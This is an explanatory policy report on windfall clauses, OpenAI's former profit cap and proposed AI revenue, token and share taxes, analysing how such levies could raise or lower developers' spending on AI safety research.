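# Windfall clauses and revenue-linked taxes on AI developers: their effects on safety investment

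## What are these levies, and how could they reach safety research?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Several proposals would make these developers give the public part of their revenue or of any very large profit. Some are taxes, such as the two bills in the US Congress that Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* compares. Others are pledges. The best known is the Windfall Clause, a company's binding promise to give away a share of its profits if they become extremely large. In this report, "levy" means any payment that a developer owes under a tax or a binding pledge.

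*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives three reasons for taxing AI: to discourage harmful activity by putting a price on it, to spread the gains and costs more evenly, and to pay for public oversight. But a levy also changes how much research a developer can afford and how much it stands to earn from that research, including research on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. A levy that reduced this safety research might do the public more harm than its revenue did good. A levy might instead increase safety research if it slowed a race between developers or if its proceeds funded the work.

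### Revenue, profit, rent and windfall

Suppose a developer earns $10 billion in revenue from AI services in a year and spends $8 billion on chips, electricity and staff, leaving a profit of $2 billion. Suppose also that its investors could have earned $1.5 billion from an equally risky investment. They needed at least that much to make this one worthwhile, and economists call the remaining $0.5 billion rent. A windfall is a very large gain that investors did not count on when they invested. Nobody can observe what investors counted on, so a windfall scheme usually needs a threshold, which in this example is $20 billion of profit.

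| $ billion | Ordinary year | Bad year | Extraordinary year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Costs | 8 | 11 | 40 |
| Profit | 2 | −1 | 60 |
| Return that investors need | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Rent | 0.5 | 0 | 58.5 |
| Payment under a 3% revenue tax | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Payment under a 20% profit tax | 0.4 | 0 | 12 |
| Payment under a 20% levy on profit above $20 billion | 0 | 0 | 8 |

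A revenue tax, also called a gross receipts tax, applies to sales before the firm subtracts its costs, so a developer owes it even in a year when it loses money. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026. An illustrative 3% revenue tax would have added about $489 million to that loss. Whether a profit tax would have applied depends on how the law defines profit, because the company's adjusted figures show an operating profit of $1.6 billion for the same six months.

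A token tax closely resembles the revenue tax. AI models break text into small units called tokens, which are often parts of words, and developers commonly charge by the token. National Law Review's *Will Businesses be Taxed for Using AI?* describes a token tax as a levy on the provider's token bill. A government could also charge a fixed sum per token.

The developer that pays a levy may not bear all of it. If the invented developer owes $0.3 billion and recovers $0.2 billion by raising prices, the pass-through (the share of a tax that reaches customers) is two thirds. Only the remaining $0.1 billion, plus whatever the firm loses in sales at the higher price, has to come from investors or from budgets such as research.

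### Safety investment, and why there may be too little of it

Safety investment is the money, staff and computing power a developer uses to make its systems less likely to cause serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for policymakers, lists many of the practices this funds. Before release, developers filter dangerous material out of training data, train models to refuse harmful requests, and hire people to attack a model to find failures ("red-teaming"). After release, they filter the model's inputs and outputs and watch for misuse.

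Much of this work needs computing power, or compute, which has other uses. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) divides a developer's compute among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. His reference case assumes that safety gets 5%. Public targets have been much higher. Gan notes that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it had then secured to one safety programme over four years, and that Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Actual spending is hard to establish. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the newspaper columnist Olson (2026) made a rough estimate that safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight. One difficulty is that some work, such as training a model on human feedback,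 makes the model both less harmful and more useful, so a developer could reasonably book the cost under either heading.

One reason a company might spend less on safety than society would want is that much of the harm from its models falls on other people. If a model helps someone make a weapon or a fraudulent video, the victims bear most of the harm, not the developer. Economists call this an externality. Faivre and Cen apply the idea to catastrophic risk, where developers collect the gains from more powerful systems while everyone, including future generations, shares the danger. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also notes that firms tend to underinvest in reducing risks when the consequences arrive long after the decision.

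The other reason is that some of the benefits of a developer's safety research go to others who did not pay for it, which is called a spillover. If one developer pays for a better method of detecting deception in AI models and its rivals copy it, the public gains, but the developer has paid the whole cost and may have helped its competitors. Publishing the research makes the spillover larger. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that each company then has a reason to wait for the others to do the work. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms may also delay entry to learn from a rival's experience, although the advantage of moving first can also push them to release too early.

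Some market pressure favours safety, since a developer whose products are unsafe can lose customers and damage its reputation. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that run a customer chatbot. The provider's safety training benefits all of them, but it recovers only part of that benefit through the negotiated access fee, so it may invest too little. The competing businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because each wants lower costs than its rivals. The model covers only everyday errors, such as bad advice, and not catastrophes.

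The 2025 safety report said that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, so the case that developers underinvest in safety rests mainly on economic theory and experience in other industries. That case seems strong for harms that fall on strangers or arrive late, but much weaker for failures that a paying customer would notice.

### Four routes from a levy to safety research

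A levy could affect safety research most directly by taking cash that a developer would otherwise have available to spend, since safety research may be among the things it cuts. The size of the effect depends on how easily the developer can find money elsewhere. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, and the hypothetical $489 million payment is less than 0.4% of that. The same rate would put much more strain on a smaller developer with nervous investors. A developer could also cover a shortfall by cutting capability research or its service to customers instead of safety research.

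The cash route mostly reduces safety spending, but its effect on risk is less clear. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of mental tasks. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives depends on how many firms are competing. Below a critical number of firms, extra resources can make the outcome safer because firms spend some of them on safety. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda as warning that the answer "isn't always to tax or restrict resources". Above that number, extra resources increase the danger, so a levy that reduced them could help.

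A levy also lowers the expected reward from research, even if the developer has plenty of cash. Expected revenue is possible future revenue weighted by its probability, as judged when the investment is made. A project that costs $5 billion and has a one-in-ten chance of bringing in $60 billion has an expected revenue of $6 billion, so it is worth trying. If a levy will take 20% of the $60 billion, expected revenue falls to $4.8 billion and the project no longer covers its cost. Gordon and Patel correctly argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that taxing a true windfall leaves the investment behind it intact. But the $60 billion would look like a windfall only to someone who saw just the successful project, because the chance of earning it was what justified the investment.

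This route affects safety research to the extent that the research earns money. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests in safety because it can charge higher fees for a safer model. Tsoy does not model a levy on those fees, but one would presumably reduce the return on safety along with other returns, putting downward pressure on the amount of safety research. Capability research would probably shrink too. Since much of the danger comes from more capable systems, a fall in safety spending would not by itself show that the world had become less safe.

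A levy could also affect safety by changing how developers compete. If the first developer to reach some level of capability can expect an enormous prize, each has a reason to hurry and skip precautions that take time. A levy that shrinks the prize may ease that pressure. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, illustrates how large the effect might be. In its model, three competing developers rush through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If arriving early no longer improves a developer's chance of winning the prize, the period lasts 55 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 12%. The scenario is illustrative, and Gan took the 75% from an outside forecast. The model also holds the safety share of compute fixed, so the results concern speed, not safety spending.

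In Gan's model, only some levies would slow the race and so encourage more care. Each developer's payoff has a part that goes only to the winner and a part that every survivor keeps. A levy that took the same percentage of both would reduce the payoff without changing the developer's best choice of speed. To slow the race, a levy has to take a larger percentage of the winner's part. A windfall clause might do this, but a flat revenue tax would not.

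Finally, the proceeds may pay for safety work directly. The sums could be large compared with present public spending. According to Faivre and Cen, the US budget for 2026 provided at least $55 million for AI research initiatives at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that develops technical standards. The hypothetical 3% tax on half a year of one company's revenue would bring in almost nine times as much. Spending the proceeds this way would tend to raise safety investment, on two conditions. The law has to include an earmark, a rule that reserves the proceeds for a stated purpose, or the money may go to something unrelated. The public money also has to add to what developers spend on safety, not replace it.

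The central question about these proposals is whether the four routes together lead to more or less safety research. The answer need not be the same for every levy. A revenue tax that starts next year takes cash as soon as it begins, whereas a pledge to share profits that may never arrive takes none today and works, if at all, through expectations.

### Why much of the evidence comes from drug pricing

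AI levies have almost no track record. The Israeli business newspaper Globes, in *באוצר מכינים את הקרקע למהפכת מס מחשש לצמצום חד של משרות*, reported that no country yet imposes a special tax on AI. Virginia lawmakers approved what may be the nearest equivalent, a tax on data centres' electricity use, which Faivre and Cen describe as apparently the first of its kind in the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* quotes one sceptic who doubts that tax authorities could settle what counts as a single token.

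The best substitute evidence comes from drug companies. They spend heavily on research, most of their candidate drugs fail, and a few successes pay for the rest. When governments change what a successful drug can expect to earn, for instance by regulating prices or extending insurance to more patients, economists can study what happens to research. They often report an elasticity of innovation, the percentage change in research output that follows a one percent change in expected revenue. With an elasticity of 0.5, a levy that cut expected revenue by 10% would cut research output by about 5%. These figures are relevant to the expected-reward route, but much less so to the race between developers or the use of the proceeds. Even for expected rewards the comparison is imperfect, because a drug company generally cannot sell a new drug until it has run trials of its safety and effectiveness,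 while an AI developer can often sell a model without doing the safety research the public would most like to see.

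## How does the Windfall Clause work?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sketched the idea of a windfall clause in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and the reference entry *Windfall Clause* credits him with proposing it first. Bostrom wanted companies and governments to agree, well before anyone built a machine far more capable than people, that such a machine should benefit everyone. A firm could show its agreement by adopting a clause that let shareholders keep all profits up to a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and shared anything above it among all of humanity. Bostrom thought signing would cost almost nothing, because any given firm was extremely unlikely to reach the ceiling and investors ordinarily ignore such remote possibilities.

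Under that version, the firm gives up every dollar above the ceiling. A firm that reached it would have no financial reason to earn more and a strong reason to hide its earnings. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) replaced the ceiling with rates that rise in steps and worked out much of the law a contract would need. They wrote it at the University of Oxford with some funding from OpenAI, which also employed O'Keefe. They support the idea but say they are "not very confident" that firms should adopt it, all things considered.

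The contract is between a signatory, the firm that promises the money, and a distributor, the body that receives it and spends it for the public good. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible distributors: a fund that pays for the most cost-effective projects to improve people's lives, a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, and a fund that applies AI to the United Nations' development goals. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, has suggested a similar fund that belongs to all of humanity. None of these plans reserves money for AI safety research. A clause would fund such research only if the distributor chose to or the contract set money aside for it.

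Companies might sign out of self-interest. O'Keefe and colleagues expect signing to earn a firm goodwill among customers and make recruiting easier, and they cite one study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. They also doubt that a firm earning a vast windfall amid mass unemployment could keep it. Governments would probably try to tax or seize the money, so a signatory may be giving away profits it would have lost anyway.

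### Six aims and a schedule

The heart of the contract is a formula that turns a year's profits into a payment. O’Keefe and colleagues set six aims for it:

- **Transparency.** Outsiders should find it easy to check whether the firm has paid what it owes.
- **Scale-sensitivity.** The payment should depend on the size of the world economy, since a profit that looks astonishing today might look modest after decades of fast growth.
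- **Adequacy.** The payment should be large enough to make a real difference to the problems behind the proposal, such as lost jobs and extreme inequality.
- **Pre-windfall commitment.** The firm should start paying small sums well before it earns a windfall. The distributor could then learn its job while little is at stake, and the firm would struggle to argue later that it had never meant the promise seriously.
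- **Incentive alignment.** The firm should always keep more money when it earns more. Otherwise it might hold its profits down, for instance through unnecessary capital spending.
- **Competitiveness.** The payments should not cripple the firm against rivals that never signed, and should leave it enough to reinvest.

*The Windfall Clause* offers an illustrative schedule of rates that works like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its bracket.

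| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of that slice the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% |

Profit here means income before income tax, including the income of subsidiaries. The 1% rate is roughly what a typical large American company already gives to charity, and the 20% rate is close to the US federal corporate tax rate of 21%. O'Keefe and colleagues associate "windfall" with profits above 1% of world output, and found no company in history that had earned that much.

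In the proposal's worked example, a signatory earns $5 trillion in profit from AI in 2060, when the OECD forecasts world output of $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The firm gives nothing on its first $268 billion of profit, which equals 0.1% of world output. It gives 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion, which brings it to the second threshold, 1% of world output. It gives 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of the firm's profit. Each rate applies only to the profit above its threshold, so the amount owed does not jump when the firm crosses one.

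In 2018 only one company had passed even the 0.1% threshold, according to O'Keefe and colleagues. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, earned about $111 billion, or 0.129% of world output. Apple came second with about $60 billion, short of the $86 billion it needed.

World output in 2025 was about $117 trillion, which put the threshold at $117 billion. Apple, Microsoft and Alphabet have since passed it, each reporting a higher pre-tax profit for its 2025 financial year. They would still have owed very little. Microsoft, for example, made about $124 billion before tax, so it would have paid 1% of roughly $7 billion, or $70 million. Anthropic made an operating loss in the first half of 2026 and would have paid nothing. The 20% rate starts at 1% of world output, and even the most profitable company is several hundred billion dollars short of that, according to the Future of Life Institute. At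 present profits, a clause on this schedule would take almost no money from any company's safety research.

### What would signing cost?

O'Keefe and colleagues estimated what the promise would cost a firm. They assumed that a firm in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning the $5 trillion profit by 2060, after which it would owe $488.12 billion every year forever, and a 99% chance of never owing anything. A later payment costs a firm less because it can invest the money in the meantime, so they discounted the payments at 10% a year, roughly what it costs an internet software firm to raise capital.

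Their formula multiplies a payment by 0.9 for each year of waiting. The first payment falls 41 years after 2019, so the whole stream is worth, in billions of dollars,

488.12 × (0.9⁴¹ + 0.9⁴² + 0.9⁴³ + …) = 488.12 × 0.9⁴¹ ÷ 0.1 ≈ 64.9.

A 1% chance of owing $64.9 billion has an expected cost of $649 million. Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave about $414 million that year in the same 2010 dollars. On these assumptions, the expected cost of signing the clause is about 60% more than Gilead gave.

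The formula mistakenly values $1 due next year at 90 cents. If money grows by 10% a year, that $1 is worth $1 divided by 1.1, or about 91 cents. This small difference compounds over 41 years and more. Dividing by 1.1 for each year makes the stream worth about $108 billion and the expected cost about $1.1 billion, two thirds more than the published figure.

The result depends much more on the assumed probability and date of the windfall. The table below shows the effect of changing each assumption separately and then both together, with the annual payment held at $488.12 billion and the discount rate at 10% a year.

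| Chance of a windfall | First payment | Expected cost of signing today |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | in 41 years | $1.1 billion |
| 10% | in 41 years | $10.8 billion |
| 1% | in 10 years | $20.7 billion |
| 10% | in 10 years | $207 billion |

Raising the chance of windfall profits from 1% to 10% multiplies the cost by ten, and bringing the first payment forward by 31 years multiplies it by about nineteen. A one-in-ten chance of such profits within a decade is still a bold assumption for any single firm. But investors who pay very high prices for shares in loss-making developers presumably see some chance of such profits, so the clause would be expensive for them.

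In every row of the table, though, the clause takes the same 9.8% of the windfall profits. An investor who buys into a developer mainly for the chance of enormous profits loses nearly a tenth of the value of that chance, however small the chance is. Dollar figures such as $649 million look low partly because, on the same assumptions, the windfall itself is worth only a few billion dollars today.

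Much of the legal argument also depends on the low estimate. Company directors must act in the interests of the corporation, and courts in Delaware, where a large share of major American companies are incorporated, have considered whether corporate gifts are reasonable. As a guide, they have used the federal limit on tax-deductible corporate donations, 10% of taxable income. A gift of several hundred billion dollars could easily exceed that. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing, as it would a grant of stock options. In 2005 Facebook gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options that eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay for a company worth about $100 million earlier that year, but nobody knew then how much the options would earn.

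This reading of the law seems reasonable, but it protects the clause only while a windfall is remote. A board that signed away an expected $207 billion would struggle to present it as a modest gift in return for goodwill. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a firm with a clear prospect of a windfall is less likely to sign, and call the project time-sensitive for that reason. They also suggest that a willingness to sign is evidence against an imminent windfall. If so, the clause will tend to attract the firms least likely to pay anything, at least among those that know their own prospects.

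### Would it discourage research and investment?

A windfall clause lowers the reward for extraordinary success, so it might lead a developer to do less research, including safety research. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that the effect would be large. They say windfall profits are so improbable that they make up very little of a firm's current value, so diverting some of them should barely change its present decisions. The firm also keeps half of each extra dollar even in the highest bracket.

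They add that some loss of innovation might be acceptable. Firms would sign only if they expected to gain overall. Some innovation harms people who have no say in it, and a levy on the proceeds makes the firm bear part of that harm. If one company earns more than 1% of global output, sharing the gains may also matter more than adding to them. The public has also helped pay for AI by funding basic research and the education of engineers, and can fairly expect something back.

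The claim about present value is the weakest of these. It assumes that windfall profits make up a negligible part of a developer's value, which may be true of a diversified company like Microsoft but is doubtful for a young firm whose investors are betting on transformative AI. O'Keefe and colleagues seem aware of this, since an endnote to the claim cites contrary work on venture capital, where a few extreme successes account for much of the return.

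Even though signing is voluntary, the clause could still discourage investment. A firm might sensibly sign in 2026, when the obligation looks trivial, but still be bound by it in 2040 and turn down a research project that it would have funded without the clause. How much research would be lost depends partly on how much of the windfall is rent, meaning profit beyond what the firm needed to justify investing. Smaller expected profits might also have a benefit if they made developers less hasty.

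The clause could also steer investment away from more public-spirited firms. If one developer has signed and its rival has not, new investors can expect a larger share of any windfall from the rival. O'Keefe and colleagues take this concern seriously and say that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates perverse incentives.

Their tentative answer is to let the firm pay in equity, meaning ownership of the company, instead of cash. The distributor might hold stock options, or bonds that convert into shares once the firm earns a windfall. The firm could then raise money by issuing a new class of preferred shares with a stronger claim to windfall profits than the distributor's. New investors would get their full return, and the owners who had agreed to the clause would bear its cost.

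It is hard to see how this could work without depriving the clause of most of its effect. Paying in shares rather than cash makes little difference by itself, because a firm can sell new shares to raise cash or use cash to buy shares back. Either way, the payment takes the same value from the other owners. Priority over other claims helps an investor mainly when a company cannot pay everyone, but the clause applies only when the company has had unprecedented success.

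The clause fully protects new investors only if it exempts their shares, but the firm can then shrink its obligation by issuing more exempt shares. Suppose a start-up has 100 shares when it signs and later issues 300 exempt ones to investors and staff. The clause now covers a quarter of the company, so a 20% rate becomes an effective 5%. The firm could shrink the obligation further by using the proceeds from new shares to buy back the old ones. A contract could restrict such moves, but each restriction would bring back some of the disadvantage the exemption was meant to remove.

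The problem would largely disappear if every serious competitor signed, or if a government imposed the same terms on all of them. O'Keefe and colleagues say a tax with similar aims would be highly desirable, but they favour a contract, partly because they doubt any government would tax the windfall and share the proceeds with the rest of the world.

### Could anyone enforce it?

A firm that owed hundreds of billions of dollars would have a strong incentive to avoid paying. It could try to book the profits in a subsidiary or parent company that had never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues think careful drafting can prevent most of this by binding the parent company and counting the whole group's worldwide profits. Paying the money to shareholders first would not work either, since Delaware companies must generally account for their debts before they pay dividends.

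Selling the business is harder to guard against. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a signatory gains nothing by selling its AI to a firm not bound by the clause. If the technology is worth $3 trillion, the seller should refuse any lower price, and the $3 trillion it receives will count as profit under the clause.

That reasoning holds when buyer and seller agree on the value and everyone else can see it, which may not be true early in a system's development. Suppose a developer's main shareholders privately believe that one division will soon produce a windfall, while outsiders think it is worth $20 billion. The developer sells the division at that price to a company that has not signed the clause, takes payment in the buyer's shares and passes them on to its own shareholders. Those shareholders still own much of the future windfall, but the clause applies only to the $20 billion sale, which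 may trigger no payment under today's thresholds. To challenge the deal, the distributor would have to prove what the division was worth on the day of the sale, and probably also that the people involved knew it.

Even a distributor that proved a breach might recover little. O'Keefe and colleagues are confident that the promise would bind a firm under American law, either as an ordinary contract, if the distributor agrees to do something in return, or as a charitable pledge, which American courts have tended to enforce. But they concede in an endnote that a court enforcing a pledge can sometimes limit the award to what the recipient spent in reliance on it. A distributor that had spent $5 million setting up an office might then receive only $5 million. They add that courts have often enforced such promises in full, and their examples include a 1902 California case over a promise of $2,000.

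English law poses similar difficulties. Courts award damages for a lost chance of future income unless they consider the chance merely speculative, and a judge might well take that view of a firm's chance of becoming the first ever to earn 1% of world output. A court could instead order the firm to keep its promise, but it generally will not if money would be adequate compensation, if the promise was a pure gift, or if the order would force the firm to break a contract with an innocent buyer. A court may be more willing to enforce a promise of a special class of shares than a promise of cash, because money cannot easily replace shares that the distributor could not buy elsewhere.

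Weak remedies can make it profitable for a firm to break its promise. A firm that refused to make the $488 billion payment might, for example, face a 60% chance of losing in court and paying in full, plus $1 billion in legal fees. Refusing would then cost it about $294 billion on average, $194 billion less than paying. The damage to its reputation might outweigh that saving, and some executives would keep the promise because they believed in it. But the public would be relying more on the firm's goodwill than on the contract.

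Courts might also be unable to make the firm obey. A company earning several per cent of world output would be among the most powerful organisations in existence, and O’Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that it might overwhelm its opponents in litigation, or bribe and threaten judges, lawmakers and police. They suggest, among other measures, choosing courts in countries with stable institutions, making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees, giving the distributor a stake in the company, and letting the distributor use any of the firm's AI that would be an advantage in a lawsuit. These measures might help against a firm that broadly respects the law, but would probably achieve little against one that does not. Access to the firm's AI would also depend on the firm's cooperation in a case against itself.

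### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI's 2019 profit cap is the closest a leading developer has come to a windfall clause. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit, and that year it set up a company that could raise money from investors. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, the first investors could earn no more than 100 times what they had put in, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. Profits beyond the investors' caps would go to the nonprofit, whose board managed the company. The limit depended on the size of each investment rather than on the world economy, and investors gave up everything above it, as in Bostrom's original sketch.

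The cap never came close to taking effect. In 2025 OpenAI announced that it would replace the cap with ordinary shares. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the old structure had made sense when a single developer seemed likely to dominate, but not in a field with many strong companies. Investors had also pressed for the change, and SoftBank had made part of a planned $40 billion investment conditional on a restructuring. This is one case, and the cap was much stricter than the schedule of O'Keefe and colleagues, but it is consistent with the concern that a binding limit on profits makes it harder for a developer to raise money.

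OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware had negotiated conditions. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and a right to more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years. Whether the public gained or lost depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. The Foundation's stake had value immediately, while under the old caps the nonprofit could expect little until investors had made very large returns. But the public would receive less in the extreme case that a windfall clause is meant for. If OpenAI made $10 trillion in profits above the old caps, the nonprofit would have received all of it under the previous structure. With a 26% stake, it would receive $2.6 trillion, before any extra shares and any dilution by new investors.

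The new arrangement may nonetheless be worth more to safety research than the old promise, because a distributor that owns shares, unlike one that holds only a windfall clause, can start funding such work years before any windfall. The Foundation announced that it would commit an initial $25 billion to health research and what it called AI resilience, meaning technical work to protect society from harm as AI advances. It did not say how it would divide the money.

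When OpenAI dropped its cap, no leading developer had publicly signed a windfall clause of the kind that O’Keefe and colleagues proposed.

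## Which revenue-linked taxes on AI developers have been proposed?

Unlike a windfall clause, a tax does not need a developer's consent. By late 2026, lawmakers, executives and academics had suggested dozens of AI-related taxes. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sorts the options mainly by who would pay, from data centre operators to employers that automate jobs. Only some of the 34 would depend on a developer's revenue. The table lists the main revenue-linked proposals, along with some related ones that tax electricity or ownership.

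| Proposal | What it taxes | Who pays | Rate | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act (Rep. Greg Casar) | Value of tokens or revenue from AI services, whichever yields more | Large AI companies | 2% of token value or 3% of revenue, rising with unemployment | Public jobs programmes |
| Levy suggested by Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Revenue from the use of AI models | AI developers | 3% | Redistribution, details open |
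| Surcharge suggested by Gabriel Weinberg of DuckDuckGo | Charges for tokens | Businesses that use AI | 10% | Displaced workers |
| American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (Sen. Bernie Sanders) | Ownership of the company | AI companies with receipts above $200 million | 50%, in new shares | Payments to the public, health care, education, housing |
| Data centre tax (Sen. Ron Wyden) | Receipts of data centres | Data centre operators | Undecided, "low single-digit" | Undecided, with priority for people whom AI harms economically |
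| Data Center Community Reinvestment Act (Rep. Andrea Salinas) | Electricity | Data centres above 1 megawatt | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Public land, housing, waste clean-up, infrastructure |
| Public Wealth Fund (OpenAI) | Open | Open | Open | A stake in AI-driven growth for every citizen |

None of the seven proposals sets money aside for AI safety research. Casar's bill comes closest because it would fund jobs in scientific research, according to Thomson Reuters, but that category includes every science. Unless Congress adds an earmark, these levies would affect safety research mostly by changing developers' cash, their expected rewards and the competition between them.

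### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* in the U.S. Congress on 6 August 2026. A large AI company would pay the larger of two amounts. According to PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, these are 2% of the market value of the tokens the company processes, and 3% of what it receives for AI services plus certain transactions with related companies. Those transactions are included so that a developer cannot shrink its revenue by selling cheaply to a sister firm.

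Casar told the New York Times that he wanted the double calculation because he feared companies would escape a pure token tax by changing what they call a token. TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax* reproduces part of the interview.

The revenue calculation would probably determine the tax in most cases. If a company sells all its tokens at the market price, their value equals its revenue, so 3% of revenue is more than 2% of token value. The token calculation produces the higher tax only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, which could happen to a company that gives much of its service away. A developer that earned $10 billion from AI services and also gave free users tokens worth $10 billion would owe 2% of $20 billion, or $400 million, instead of 3% of $10 billion, or $300 million.

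The bill's tax could also apply to safety research, depending on which tokens it counts. Developers run large numbers of tokens through their own models to test for dangerous behaviour. PolicyRisk describes a tax on the tokens a company processes, which could include those used in testing. The announcement from Rep. Greg Casar's office, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), describes a tax on the tokens companies sell, which would exclude them. If the tax covers all processed tokens, a developer for which the token amount was larger would pay 2% on its own safety testing.

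The 2% and 3% rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less and go up as it rises, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. The bill uses the U-4 unemployment rate, which also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they believe there is none for them. The tax would begin a year after the bill became law, and the Treasury could suspend or adjust it in an extraordinary national emergency.

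This makes the tax slightly similar to a windfall clause. If AI replaced workers on a large scale, developers would presumably be selling a lot of it, so the rate would be higher in the future that their most optimistic investors are betting on. But the trigger counts unemployment from every cause, so an ordinary recession would also raise the rate, at a time when developers' sales might be weak and investors nervous.

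Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often have no seller to tax. The bill would charge a company that runs one to reduce its workforce costs. A business that ran one for another purpose would apparently owe nothing, which would give it a small reason to switch from the paid models of developers such as Anthropic.

The money would fund a new Work Protection Administration, which would make grants for jobs in house building, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Casar wrote in The American Prospect that an AI tax should also slow job losses, so he would count some fall in AI sales as a success.

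### Suggestions from the industry

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models in a 2025 interview with the news site Axios, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. Osmonbekov reports that Amodei called it a "reasonable solution to the problem" of mass unemployment, although it was not in his economic interest.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, matches its recommendations to three levels of unemployment and proposes new taxes only at the highest. At roughly 5%, it favours help with retraining, and savings accounts for citizens that the government could fund partly with shares in AI companies. At 10%, it prioritises more generous unemployment insurance. At "unprecedented" levels, it calls for new sources of tax revenue, perhaps to pay for a basic income. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic just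 proposed taxing itself*, reports that Amodei's accompanying essay suggested taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains. Unemployment was then 4.3%, so a developer could support the whole programme and still expect to pay no new tax for years.

In April 2026, Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposed a 10% surcharge on token charges. The rate roughly matches what employers pay in payroll taxes, and the money would go into a separate fund for displaced workers. Weinberg said his company was willing to pay it. The investor Mark Cuban has also called for a token tax.

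Mallory McMorrow, while running for the Senate in Michigan, proposed what she called a modest fee on companies' use of AI, which The AI Daily Brief put at a fraction of a cent per token. Even a hundredth of a cent per token comes to $100 per million tokens, far more than developers commonly charge. For a tax of 50 cents per million tokens, the rate would have to be one twenty-thousandth of a cent per token.

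OpenAI has proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including those who own no shares, a stake in the growth that AI produces. It is unclear from this description who would pay for the fund, or how much. Jacobs reports in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb* that OpenAI's Sam Altman has also backed the idea of taxes linked to automated labour. Altman met Sanders in June 2026 to discuss public ownership and agreed that the public should have a stake in AI companies. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered when Osmonbekov asked whether they supported the taxes before Congress.

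### A tax paid in shares

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, has proposed that the government take company shares instead of cash. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require each covered company to issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held 50% of the company. A company with one billion shares would issue another billion. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company.

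The bill would cover chip makers and cloud computing companies as well as developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It applies to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, advanced robots, or AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. Some companies would have to separate their AI business from the rest, and the tax would then apply only to the AI business.

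Sanders's office calls this a one-time tax, but the text includes a second charge on later share issues. Whenever a covered company issued more shares to investors or staff, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number. AI developers raise a lot of money by selling shares and pay many researchers partly in shares, so the second charge could matter nearly as much as the first.

A seven-member commission would manage the fund, vote its shares and place directors on company boards. The bill gives the commission five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors it places could pursue those goals even against the company's financial interests. No other proposal in the table would give the public this kind of influence over what a developer spends on safety. The commission might insist on more testing before each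 release, or it might put jobs or dividends first.

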